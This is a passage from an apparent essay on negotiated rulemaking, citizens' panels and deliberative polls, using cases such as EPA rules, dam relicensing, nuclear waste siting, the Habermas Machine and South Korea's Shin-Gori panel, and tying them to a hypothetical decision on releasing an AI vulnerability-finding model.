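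Harter's point about lawsuits also has some merit. Most of the chemical industry's objections to a rule on leaking equipment concerned provisions the committee had never discussed, because the EPA had folded the negotiated text into a much larger rule. But Coglianese found that the industry also challenged the negotiated part, including its treatment of compressors, an issue the industry's own negotiators had overlooked. The tanker companies and the chemical makers objected to rules that committee members had found acceptable. A consensus covers only the issues the negotiators noticed and the people who took part, so an agency that wants to avoid lawsuits needs more than a consensus.

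Coglianese later replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had produced no credible evidence for his other claim, that negotiated rules were better. Schuck had himself proposed negotiated rules in 1979, but in 2014 he and Kochevar concluded that nobody had thoroughly refuted the core of Coglianese's criticism.

### What the participants thought

Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin instead studied whether participants thought better of negotiated rules than of ordinary ones. They interviewed more than 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules, then participants in six ordinary EPA rules matched to the negotiated ones by period, governing law, subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. They asked both groups the same questions and did not ask anyone to compare the two procedures. Participants also rated the rule and the process on a scale from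 −5 to +5.

The negotiators gave an average overall rating of 2.1, and 79% gave a positive one. Participants in ordinary rulemaking gave significantly lower ratings for the process and for the rule's efficiency and cost-effectiveness. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the type of issue, the participant's affiliation and how much the rule benefited their organisation. The clearest difference was in learning. Nearly 20% of participants in ordinary rulemaking said they had learned nothing new, while no negotiator said this. About 62% of negotiators mentioned gaining technical information, a better grasp of the issue or an understanding of other parties' positions, compared with 17% in the other group.

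Other results were about the same under both procedures:

- Nearly half of each group thought that some party had disproportionate influence (48% of negotiators and 44% of the others).
- Both groups found the agency equally responsive overall.
- About 78% of all participants thought the benefits of taking part at least matched the costs.
- The two sets of rules attracted lawsuits at similar rates.

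Negotiators used nearly twice as large a share of their available resources as participants in the ordinary process, and the burden was heaviest for small organisations. Among environmental groups, 42% had found it difficult to decide whether to join, compared with 23% of businesses. Some small groups would have preferred the less demanding ordinary process but feared that staying out of the negotiations would damage their interests.

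There are reasons to discount the ratings somewhat. EPA staff, who rated negotiation highest, were interviewed about negotiated rules but not ordinary ones, so the comparison relies on the statistical adjustment for affiliation. Coglianese pointed out that the researchers had dropped the bitter farmworker negotiation because they could not locate enough participants, and that only six of the 101 negotiators came from talks that had failed. Langbein co-wrote the original study and, with Jody Freeman, the article defending its importance, and the EPA supported the research. These problems probably don't explain all of the large gap in learning.

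Coglianese's more basic objection is that a rule can satisfy the committee that negotiated it without satisfying the public. Freeman and Langbein accept that outsiders might reject a rule that insiders like, and that nobody had measured whether they do. They argue that legitimacy matters at least as much as speed. Their argument seems right for the people who will have to carry out a rule, but it does little for a tanker company that learns of its new liability from the final text.

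### Use since the 1990s

Agencies have mostly lost interest in negotiating rules. They set up about seven committees a year in the 1990s and about three a year from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar counted 13 announcements between December 2007 and April 2013, and in 11 of them the agency had no choice. Schuck, Kochevar and others blame the decline on the upfront cost, the 1995 closure of the body that had promoted the method, and the ease of consulting people informally.

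The Education Department still negotiates regularly because Congress requires it for most rules on federal student aid. In the summer of 2025 it convened a committee on public service loan forgiveness, which did not reach consensus. The department then wrote the rule itself, which let it exclude employers it judged to have a "substantial illegal purpose". States, cities and unions sued within days of the final text that autumn.

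In November 2025 another committee did agree on how to apply new limits on graduate borrowing that Congress had set to begin in July 2026. Students on "professional" degrees may borrow up to $200,000 in total and other graduate students up to $100,000. The committee's definition of "professional" excluded nursing, and nursing organisations protested at once. The department published the definition as a proposed rule early in 2026. Members of such committees may vote for a text because the department would otherwise write one they like even less, so a unanimous vote can reflect the department's power as well as the quality of the compromise.

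### Licences for dams

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses about 1,700 American hydropower projects, usually for 30 to 50 years, according to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *The FERC Licensing Process*. When a licence nears its end, the owner has to apply for a new one, a process that should take about five years. The owner, state and federal agencies, tribes, local governments and campaign groups argue over how much water to send through the turbines and how much to leave for fish, boaters and lakeside residents. They may negotiate the terms or submit rival demands to FERC. If the new licence is late, the dam generally keeps running on annual extensions of the old one, which favours the owner.

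Schuck and Kochevar's example of success is the relicensing of four dams that International Paper owned on the Androscoggin River in Maine. Between 1994 and 1997 the company met with environmental groups and regulators, at one point every week, and made specific concessions on land and wildlife. The commission had a new agreement in what seems to have been record time. This is one case, though, and they chose it because it went well.

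In *Does collaboration affect the duration of environmental permitting processes?*, Ulibarri (2017) compared cases with more and less collaboration and found that the time to get a licence depended on the type of facility and which version of the licensing rules applied. The amount of collaboration made no difference, so lengthy bargaining doesn't seem to delay a licence. Some of the delay comes from outside the talks. Licence applicants told FERC (2020) that they had waited for other approvals, such as water quality certificates and reviews of endangered species.

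Collaboration seemed to affect the content of licences. Ulibarri scored eight licensing processes for collaboration, then traced three in detail, one each with high, medium and low scores. In the most collaborative case, the parties jointly designed a way of running the dam that would improve several resources and that the owner was likely to carry out as written. In the middle case, a mix of negotiation and regulators' orders produced terms that dealt with only some of those resources. In the least collaborative case, the licence did not address environmental concerns that participants had raised. These three cases show how collaboration might shape a licence, but not how often it does or what happened to the fish. *Collaboration in Federal Hydropower Licensing* surveyed 270 participants but asked them to predict the environmental and economic effects. Its review of earlier work found almost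 no studies of the effects on the managed rivers themselves.

### Nuclear waste in Nevada and Ontario

Dam owners and campaigners can make trade-offs between water flows and habitat, but a community must accept or refuse a nuclear waste repository as a whole, and accepting one is permanent.

In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to study several sites for burying used fuel from power stations. Five years later it ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plant. The law let Nevada object, but Congress could override the objection by a simple majority in each house, and it did so in 2002. The department applied for a licence in 2008. After a new administration turned against the project, Congress stopped funding it in 2011.

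Canada's first proposal for burying nuclear waste deep underground failed in 1998, when a federal panel concluded that it looked safe on technical grounds but lacked broad public support. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear power companies fund, then designed a site search that depended on consent. In 2010 it invited communities to volunteer, and 22 did. It paid them for taking part in studies, let them withdraw, and promised not to build without a willing host.

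| | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Site near Ignace, Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| How the site emerged | Congress named it in 1987 | Volunteers came forward from 2010, and the organisation chose among them in 2024 |
| Local veto | The state could object, but Congress could override it | The municipality and the First Nation each had to agree |
| Payments on offer | $10 million a year, and $20 million a year once waste arrived, if Nevada gave up its right to object | About C$170 million to Ignace over some 80 years, and a separate agreement with the First Nation |
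| Result | Nevada refused the money, and the project stalled after the government had spent about $15 billion | Both hosts agreed, and regulatory review comes next |

By 2024 only two areas remained. In Ignace, 77% of those polled were in favour, and the council voted yes. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted to go ahead with detailed studies, but said this was not final approval. The organisation then chose the site, 14 years after the search began. It does not expect to bury any fuel before the 2040s, and the agreement could still fail before then.

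The Canadian veto had already stopped a project. In 2020 the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted 1,058 to 170 against a separate repository for less radioactive waste near Lake Huron, and the electricity company behind it abandoned the plan after about fifteen years of work. Nevada had good reason to doubt that its own objection would count for as much, and the offer of money required it to stop objecting.

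Two cases can't isolate the effect of consent. Ontario gets about half its electricity from nuclear power, and Canada has far less waste to bury than the United States. The result also depends on who counts as the host. Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, supported the project while the state fought it. Ignace is about 40 kilometres from the Ontario site, and another First Nation in the region went to court because the organisation had not treated it as a host. Congress might have obtained consent if it had needed only the county's, and the Canadians might have failed if they had needed consent from every neighbouring community.

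### Which disputes these methods settle

In the years that these studies cover, the EPA chose which rules to negotiate, and the Act tells agencies to choose those likely to end in agreement. If the EPA did so, a 50% lawsuit rate looks even worse for the procedure. Freeman and Langbein suggest that agencies may instead have negotiated their most contentious rules, which would otherwise have attracted still more lawsuits. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants described the negotiated rules as more complicated, even after the researchers allowed for how much people had learned. But Coglianese found that the EPA had not reserved negotiation for its costliest rules. Four of the twelve negotiated rules counted as "major", about the same proportion as in the sample he used to compare durations. Because rules were not randomly assigned to negotiation, nobody can say exactly what it added.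 The safest reading is that negotiation informs and satisfies the people who take part, but has not been shown to save time or keep rules out of court.

The subjects the EPA chose for negotiation are a better guide to what negotiation can settle. Among the negotiators, 58% said the issues concerned compliance and implementation, such as who must do what and by when, while 52% of participants in ordinary rules pointed to the standard itself, such as how much pollution to allow. This reflects the agency's choices and doesn't prove that committees can't handle harder questions. Participants rated the process about a point higher when a standard was one of the main issues. Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best with a moderate number of easily identified parties who have something to concede. Their example of a poor fit is national school standards, which a 2002 law required the Education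 Department to negotiate. So many people had a stake that four non-profit groups and a parent sued over who sat on the committee.

A committee on the flaw-finder could probably settle how long the developer must keep a flaw secret, who installs the repairs and who pays for them. It would find it harder to settle whether to release the model at all, unless a regulator will decide if the talks fail. The Ontario search did settle a yes-or-no question, by looking for people who would say yes. That can work for a repository because most of the danger stays where the waste is, but the break-ins that follow a release could happen at any clinic that runs the same software, including clinics that would never have volunteered.

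## How citizens' panels reach a recommendation

A citizens' panel puts the question to ordinary people, whereas a negotiation over the flaw-finder would include only parties with something to gain or lose, and might leave out some of the clinics at risk. An organiser usually picks the members by lot, gives them time to study the question and hear the opposing sides, and asks what they recommend. Members have no veto and nothing to trade. In the worked table, each member has to judge how the developer's loss of 90 from withholding compares with the clinics' loss of 45 from vetted release, because the three parties' scores cannot provide that comparison.

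*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes several panel formats. A citizens' jury has up to about two dozen members and a consensus conference about 14, and both try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly is larger (British Columbia's had about 160 members) and meets over several weekends. A deliberative poll brings several hundred people together for a weekend, but they make no joint decision. They fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions, and the organisers report how their answers changed. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the deliberative poll, and he and his collaborators have produced much of the best evidence on what discussion does, so they have an interest in favourable results.

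### Choosing the members

Choosing panel members by lottery stops the parties from filling the panel with their supporters, but people can still decline to take part. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the British Parliament commissioned, sent invitations to 30,000 households in 2019. About 1,750 people replied that they were available, and the organisers drew 110 from them. They balanced the group by age, education and similar traits, and also by how worried people were about climate change. People who care most about a subject are the most likely to give up their weekends for it, so a panel balanced only by age and sex could overrepresent them.

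The organiser also decides which population to draw from. America in One Room, a deliberative poll on national policy held in Dallas in 2019, drew only registered voters, so it included no undocumented immigrants, though immigration was one of its five subjects. Many participants spoke about their undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

A panel chosen by a perfect lottery can still leave out the people with most at stake. If one adult in a hundred worked at a clinic like those in the worked table, a panel of 100 would have a 37% chance of including none of them. The organiser can reserve seats for such people, which makes the panel less representative, or invite them as witnesses, which lets them speak but not vote.

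### Briefings, experts and small groups

Members first receive briefing material. For America in One Room, subject experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked the text, which gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each of 47 proposals. Opponents who have approved a briefing will find it harder to attack the result as rigged.

But the choice of proposals matters as much as the balance of arguments about each one. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* reports that Fishkin and his colleagues asked a group of liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals for a later deliberative poll about democratic reforms. Both sides might overlook an idea that would be obvious to a local election clerk. A briefing on the flaw-finder that listed only the three options in the worked table would leave out delayed publication,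 which met every party's acceptance bar.

In a deliberative poll, the organisers assign members at random to small groups, which talk through the arguments and agree on questions for a panel of competing experts, so members choose what the experts talk about. Members of America in One Room could also send questions to neutral fact checkers. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement* compares the Irish Citizens' Assembly, whose members heard experts in person, with a Dutch exercise in which more than 10,000 people compared climate policies online using experts' estimates of their effects. The online exercise reached far more people, but participants who doubted an estimate could not question the person who made it.

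Moderators keep the small groups civil, make sure everyone speaks, and hide their own opinions. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Moderation matters because ordinary discussion can push people apart. Cass Sunstein argued that like-minded groups drift towards extremes because members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour and adjust their views to match the people around them. A balanced briefing and a random mix of members make the arguments less one-sided. Confidential questionnaires, with no show of hands, reduce the pressure to conform.

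In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined the small groups in 21 deliberative polls to see whether discussion made members' views more alike, pushed them to an extreme or pulled them towards the views of the socially advantaged. They found no strong or regular pattern of any of these effects. They also stress that the effects depend on the design, so the result may not hold for panels without balanced briefings or trained moderators.

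### Drafting and voting

Juries and assemblies then have to turn their discussions into written recommendations. Typically, small groups write drafts, the staff merge the ones that overlap, and the whole panel amends the drafts and votes on them. Merging gives the staff a good deal of power. If one group writes "release only after clinics have installed repairs" and another writes "release with help for clinics", a merged draft that says "release while supporting clinics" drops the first group's condition. Members can guard against such changes by insisting on approving the merged text before the vote.

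The order of votes can also affect the result. In 2004 the British Columbia assembly on the province's voting system first chose between two alternatives to the existing system, by 123 votes to 31. It then recommended the winner over the existing system by 146 to 7. This order is natural, but in a voting cycle it would have favoured the existing system, which was not in the first vote. The margin was so large that the order made no difference.

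A panel's recommendation also depends on its voting threshold. Suppose 62 of 100 members want vetted release of the flaw-finder. That recommendation passes by simple majority but fails under the 80% rule used by the newDemocracy Foundation, which organises panels in Australia. A high threshold makes a recommendation harder to dismiss, but it also lets 21 members block any recommendation, which brings back the problem of vetoes and defaults. Publishing the full count for every option, with the minority's reasons, avoids much of this. A regulator learns more from "62 for vetted release, 27 for withholding, 11 for full release" than from a report with no recommendation because no option reached 80 votes.

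### What discussion can change

Discussion is meant to do three things. It can correct members' factual beliefs. For example, a member who supported vetted release because it repairs many flaws may learn that each published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. It can add options, since people who understand why the clinics object are better able to devise something the clinics would accept. And it can lead members to arrange the options along the same scale, even if they still disagree about which is best.

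Fishkin, Siu and their colleagues report that when researchers running deliberative polls separated the briefing from the rest of the weekend, people who only received information hardly changed their opinions. They think people weigh arguments more carefully when they expect to give reasons to others and believe that their view counts. Someone in a group of 13 has more reason to study trade policy than one voter among millions.

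A panel can reach a recommendation without unanimity, which is unrealistic for a group of any size. Some advocates hoped that rational discussion would produce unanimity and make voting unnecessary.

### Rankings that line up on one scale

Majority votes cannot run in a cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. Few large groups meet that condition exactly, so List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured how close groups came to it. For each possible ordering of the options they counted the people whose rankings fit it, and took the ordering that fitted the most. The measure is

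S = m / n,

where m is the number of people who fit the best ordering and n is the size of the group. In the worked table, S is 1 with the original scores and two-thirds once the clinics rank vetted release last.

Two-thirds is also the lowest possible value with three options and no ties. A ranking of three options fails to fit a line only if it puts the middle option last. At least one option must be ranked last by no more than a third of the group, so placing that option in the middle makes at least two-thirds of the rankings fit. The minimum falls as options are added, to one-third for four and two-fifteenths for five. A higher S makes a cycle less likely, but only a value of 1 rules cycles out.

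The researchers used nine deliberative polls in which people ranked options on 13 issues before and after discussion. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the polls, which were about how to meet demand for power. The others were about the British monarchy, an Australian republic, and an airport and shared property taxes in New Haven, Connecticut.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average S before | Average change after discussion |
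|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, New Haven taxes) | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High (monarchy, republic, New Haven airport) | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

Discussion brought people's rankings closer to fitting a single scale on the less familiar issues, but on average it made no difference on the famous ones, where people had presumably argued over the options for years. The number of options varies between issues and affects the measure's minimum value, but the pattern remained after a rough adjustment for this.

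Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues use an example about power stations to explain how people can see a choice in the same way and still disagree about what to choose. Members learn that gas is cleaner than coal but costs more, and that wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, and order the options from coal to gas to wind. Each member then picks a favourite and ranks the others by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about cost and someone who cares most about clean air still want opposite things, but a majority vote will settle on the median member's favourite, which both can recognise as a compromise.

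Another possible explanation is that members copy the rankings of politicians they like, but the evidence suggests this is not the full explanation. S rose by 0.15 among the better-informed participants, those who answered more factual questions correctly at the end, and by 0.05 among the rest. On the three famous issues, it rose by 0.08 among the better informed and fell by 0.11 among the others, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. The researchers could therefore compare people who had already discussed a subject with people who had not, and they found that most of the gain came from the discussion itself.

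One remaining worry is that the scale may come from the organisers. The largest gain was on New Haven's taxes, where the options already differed by degree, from no sharing between towns to compulsory sharing. A briefing on the flaw-finder that presented vetted release as the middle way between two extremes would encourage the panel to see it that way. The clinics complain that vetted release leaves them with the danger and none of the defence. That complaint doesn't fit on the scale, so a panel could line up its rankings by overlooking a real objection. The risk would be lower if the panel heard from the clinics before seeing any ordering of the options. On this evidence, a panel would also do more to line up rankings if it met early, before the release of such models becomes a well-known dispute.

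### America in One Room

The Dallas poll tested the effect of discussion on people who were already deeply divided. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters, 523 of whom completed the weekend. It also recruited a control group of 844, who answered the questionnaire twice without taking part. From September 19 to 22, 2019, the participants alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 and sessions with experts on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

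Fishkin, Siu and their colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Republicans started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats at the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. Some of the participants' opinions then changed by very large amounts.

| Proposal | Party that moved most | Support before | Support after |
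|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

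The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group, which hardly moved. Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards each other on all 26. Some of them would drift inwards on any second questionnaire, because a person at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. But drift does not explain the result, which held on all 26 proposals after comparison with people in the control group.

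The parties' ratings sometimes moved closer without a compromise. Both parties turned against the savings bond. Both became more favourable to the trade agreement, with Republicans moving from opposition to support. Among the 21 proposals that had been less polarised, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

Participants also came to feel more warmly toward the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The people with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. In a deployment dispute, this may be as useful as the changes in policy views, because the losing side is more likely to accept a decision from people it doesn't despise.

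### Opinions after the panel goes home

Linnerooth-Bayer expects people to change their minds back when they return to their organisations and allies. She illustrates this with a scene from *The Wind in the Willows* in which Toad promises his friends at Toad Hall that he will reform, then breaks the promise. When they reproach him, he answers, "O, yes, yes, in there". She explains that people's values and beliefs depend on the groups they belong to, and a weekend away interrupts those ties only temporarily.

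The follow-up to America in One Room largely supports her on policy. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from most liberal to most conservative. By July 2020, ten months after the Dallas event, the scores had moved much of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group.

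Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, voting intentions in the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the real result, while those of the participants favoured him by 28.2 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which led participants to follow the campaign and connect their vote to their views on policy. A gap this large calls for some caution, because people who agree to fly to Dallas for a long weekend may differ from people who only answer a survey in ways the researchers' comparisons could miss.

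Fishkin and colleagues also argue that fading opinions do not spoil a panel's advice. A panel is meant to find out what the public would think after hearing both sides, and members' later return to their usual news and friends has no bearing on that. This is a good defence for people chosen by lot, who speak for no organisation and have no further part in the decision, but it is much weaker for the parties themselves. If a clinic's director accepts vetted release on Sunday and her colleagues talk her out of it by Wednesday, the agreement is lost. The wider public poses a similar problem, because millions of people who never attended will judge the recommendation with opinions like those the members held before they arrived.

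### Three accounts of a landslide

Linnerooth-Bayer and her colleagues designed a process in southern Italy that did not require anyone to change their mind. A landslide had struck the town of Nocera Inferiore in 2005, and by 2010 residents still disagreed about how to protect it. The researchers interviewed 43 people with a stake in the question, surveyed 373 residents, and sorted what they heard into three accounts of the problem.

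- People had overdeveloped the mountain. The town should turn to nature, with hiking trails, parks and organic gardens.
- Rain had become more severe. The town needed at least some concrete, such as holding ponds and barriers.
- Money was short. The town should compare costs and benefits, which might mean moving the few households in the most dangerous places.

Eighteen residents then took part in a series of meetings. The organisers had selected them for their different views, not by lot. Each participant joined the group whose account came closest to their own, and each group rewrote its account until it fitted its members' views. The groups then worked separately with engineers, who turned each account into a detailed package of protective measures within a fixed budget. The groups negotiated with one another only after this, and settled on a fourth package that combined elements of all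 three.

Researchers in this tradition call such a result a "clumsy solution", because it follows from no single view of the problem, and they consider that a strength. As with Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, residents who wanted trees and residents who wanted concrete could support the same plan for different reasons, so neither had anything to take back when they returned to their friends. (The agreement came in 2011, and building began in 2018 after a long tender, according to weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy*.)

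The most transferable idea seems to be having the engineers work for each group in turn. In most consultations, experts prepare the options and then ask the public to comment, so people who see the problem differently find no option they can support. At Nocera Inferiore, the people who wanted trees had a costed design to bargain with. For the flaw-finder, engineers could help one group design a release with strict vetting, help another design a programme to replace the clinics' old software, and help a third draft a plan to withhold the model while the developer repaired the most widely used programs itself.

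The process was small, though, and had advantages that other disputes lack. The participants knew from the first meeting that they were supposed to finish with a compromise, and they could split the budget between protective measures, choosing fewer barriers and more trees. A dispute over whether to release a model at all leaves less to divide, unless the parties add conditions and services to the negotiation, as bargainers do.

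### AI as a mediator

Panels are expensive because they need rooms, travel and trained moderators. By 2019, Fishkin and his collaborators had built an automated moderator for small groups on video. It runs the discussion but leaves the conclusions to the participants. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* a system that drafts the group's statement. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who traced the legitimacy of laws to free discussion among equals.

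The system worked with small groups, mostly of about five people in Britain, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote down an opinion in private. A language model read the opinions and drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse, and another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system then combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the draft that would beat each of the others one-on-one, if there is one. The group members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, which the system used to produce a revised statement.

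The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. People who exchanged opinions without a mediator did not converge in this way. The revised statements kept the majority's position but gave weight to the minority's criticisms. The researchers obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, balanced to resemble the British population.

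The system's margin over human mediators is modest, and the mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive, not professionals. The comparison therefore shows that the system can draft better than an amateur in a short exercise, which would still be useful to a panel that has to condense 500 comments overnight. The system does not check facts, and its users do not talk to one another, so they miss the contact that seems to have warmed feelings between the parties in Dallas. Habermas would have had reason to object, since in his theory people reach agreement by answering each other's reasons, not by approving a text.

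Researchers have since turned from testing whether the drafting works to testing whether people want it. In a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, published in 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch had some participants read about discussions that AI would help to run and others about discussions run by humans. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion, and people who saw AI as risky reacted most strongly. If a panel on releasing an AI system used AI to help run its discussions, the citizens most worried about the technology would be the most likely to stay away, so the panel would lean towards release from the start.

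AI can also help on a larger scale without writing a common statement. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents about the future of the area, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort the replies. Nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. On more than half of the ideas, at least 80% of voters agreed with each other. The exercise showed how much residents had in common, but people easily agree that they want more restaurants and shorter waits for a doctor. The votes do not show whether residents would accept what each idea would require them to give up.

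A machine that searches for statements people will endorse has a similar weakness, because vague statements are the easiest for everyone to accept. The developer, the regulator and the clinics could all approve a sentence saying that powerful security tools should reach those who need them and that vulnerable organisations should be protected, but that sentence fits all three options in the worked table. An organiser can prevent this by requiring every draft to name the option it supports and who will bear the remaining harm, and by having members vote on the drafts instead of relying on predicted votes.

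## What became of panel recommendations

A panel's recommendation takes effect only when somebody with power acts on it. The developer, a regulator or a legislature still has to make the decision and defend it to people who took no part, even if 62 of 100 members favour vetted release of the flaw-finder. The record of panels therefore depends largely on what governments and companies did afterwards, sometimes years later.

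### South Korea's half-built reactors

The closest precedent for a yes-or-no launch decision concerned two South Korean nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. Moon Jae-in promised in his 2017 presidential campaign to stop building them. By the time he won, the project was 28.8% complete, and cancelling it would have badly hurt the local economy. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) recounts that in June Moon left the decision to a citizens' panel and promised to follow it. Construction stopped about two weeks later, and the organising committee had roughly three months to do its work.

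The committee surveyed 20,006 people by telephone and drew 500 from those willing to take part, balancing them by age, sex and opinion of the reactors. Of the 500, 471 stayed to the end. The participants studied for a month before they met. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, they had a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter, and half the copies reversed the order of the two chapters. Experts checked the numbers in these chapters but not the other arguments. The participants spent October 13 to 15 together, hearing both sides and talking in groups of nine or ten.

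| | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the three-day forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice between the two | 59.5% | 40.5% | |

Of the 362 forum members who arrived with an opinion, only 11 left with the opposite one. Of the 109 who arrived undecided, 64 left in favor of finishing the reactors and 36 in favor of cancelling them. The researchers had no control group, so nobody can say how many of the undecided would have made up their minds without the forum.

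Moon accepted the result two days after the committee announced it. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he asked people who had backed his campaign pledge to respect the recommendation. Many environmental groups said they respected it, according to Jung (2017), in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*. Opposition parties demanded an apology for the pause, which Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-run company building the reactors, estimated had cost about 100 billion won. Still, the dispute, which had divided the country, ended about four months after Moon called for the panel.

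Some critics reasonably complained that stopping work before the vote put pressure on members to choose cancellation, and others that the timetable was too short for such a large decision. Members themselves complained that an hour was not enough for nine or ten people to speak. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, found that many members used their open-ended answers on the last day to ask the government to protect or compensate people living near the plant. The preparatory material had barely touched on this subject, but the campaign for cancellation had raised it in its closing presentation, just before the final survey. Kim and Yim blame recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one heard last. The members may equally have heard something important for the first time, and the campaign lost the vote despite the speech. Either way, an organiser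 could easily leave a day between the last speech and the vote.

### One recommendation lasted and the other did not

The Shin-Gori panel also advised on how much nuclear power the country should use. Of its members, 53.2% wanted less, 35.5% wanted the same amount and 9.7% wanted more. Moon took this advice too and kept his policy of building no more reactors after these two.

That policy lasted five years, until Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, scrapped it in 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Operating permit issued for South Korea's Saeul 3*. KHNP has since started building two other reactors, one in May 2025 and one in May 2026. When Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025, the government reportedly paused plans for two more for what South Korean media, cited in NucNet's *South Korea announces plans for two new large-scale nuclear plants* (2026), called a "public consensus process".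 The climate ministry held two policy discussions and an opinion poll but did not convene a panel, and the minister confirmed the plans in January 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (2026). In October the nuclear regulator allowed two reactors that were past the end of their 40-year design lives to run for another ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027* (2026).

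Shin-Gori 5 and 6 are now called Saeul 3 and 4. According to Patel (2026), in *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*, KHNP strengthened Saeul 3 during construction to meet newer safety requirements. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction in April 2026, although it shut down twice during testing. The World Nuclear Association expects a decision on Saeul 4's licence in December (*South Korea*).

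The panel's answer to the narrow question has therefore survived under three presidents. But it was easy to uphold, because Yoon wanted more reactors and each month of building made these two more expensive to cancel. A Japanese case suggests that a vote to cancel would have been harder to uphold. In August 2012 Japan's government held a deliberative poll on how much nuclear power the country should use by 2030. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* quotes James Fishkin calling it the first that any government had commissioned before a national decision. Matsui (2020), comparing the Japanese and Korean polls, notes that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The government then set a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor dropped the goal.

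A government that decides against new reactors has to keep refusing to build them, whereas finishing a reactor is done once. If a panel told the developer to withhold the flaw-finder, the company would likewise have to keep withholding it, and its next chief executive could release it at any time.

### Ireland's referendums

Irish governments have held referendums on six of the constitutional changes that panels recommended, and a referendum result has more force than a minister's promise. The first panel, the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. Later assemblies had 99 citizens and a chair.

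| Proposal | Year of referendum | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 2015 | 62% |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 | 2015 | 27% |
| Remove the constitutional ban on abortion | 2018 | 66% |
| Remove the offence of blasphemy | 2018 | 65% |
| Widen the definition of the family beyond marriage | 2024 | 32% |
| Replace a clause on women's duties in the home with one on care | 2024 | 26% |

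Abortion was the hardest of these. Politicians had avoided it for years because any position would lose them votes. In 2017 the assembly recommended a more liberal law than many politicians expected, a parliamentary committee largely agreed, and the referendum followed the next year. By then the government could present the change as something ordinary people had asked for after studying the issue.

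The two defeats in 2024 are harder to blame on the assembly, because the government did not use its wording. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government proposed only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and some disability campaigners opposed this as too weak. Other voters found the proposals confusing or saw no need for them, so the assembly's text might have lost too.

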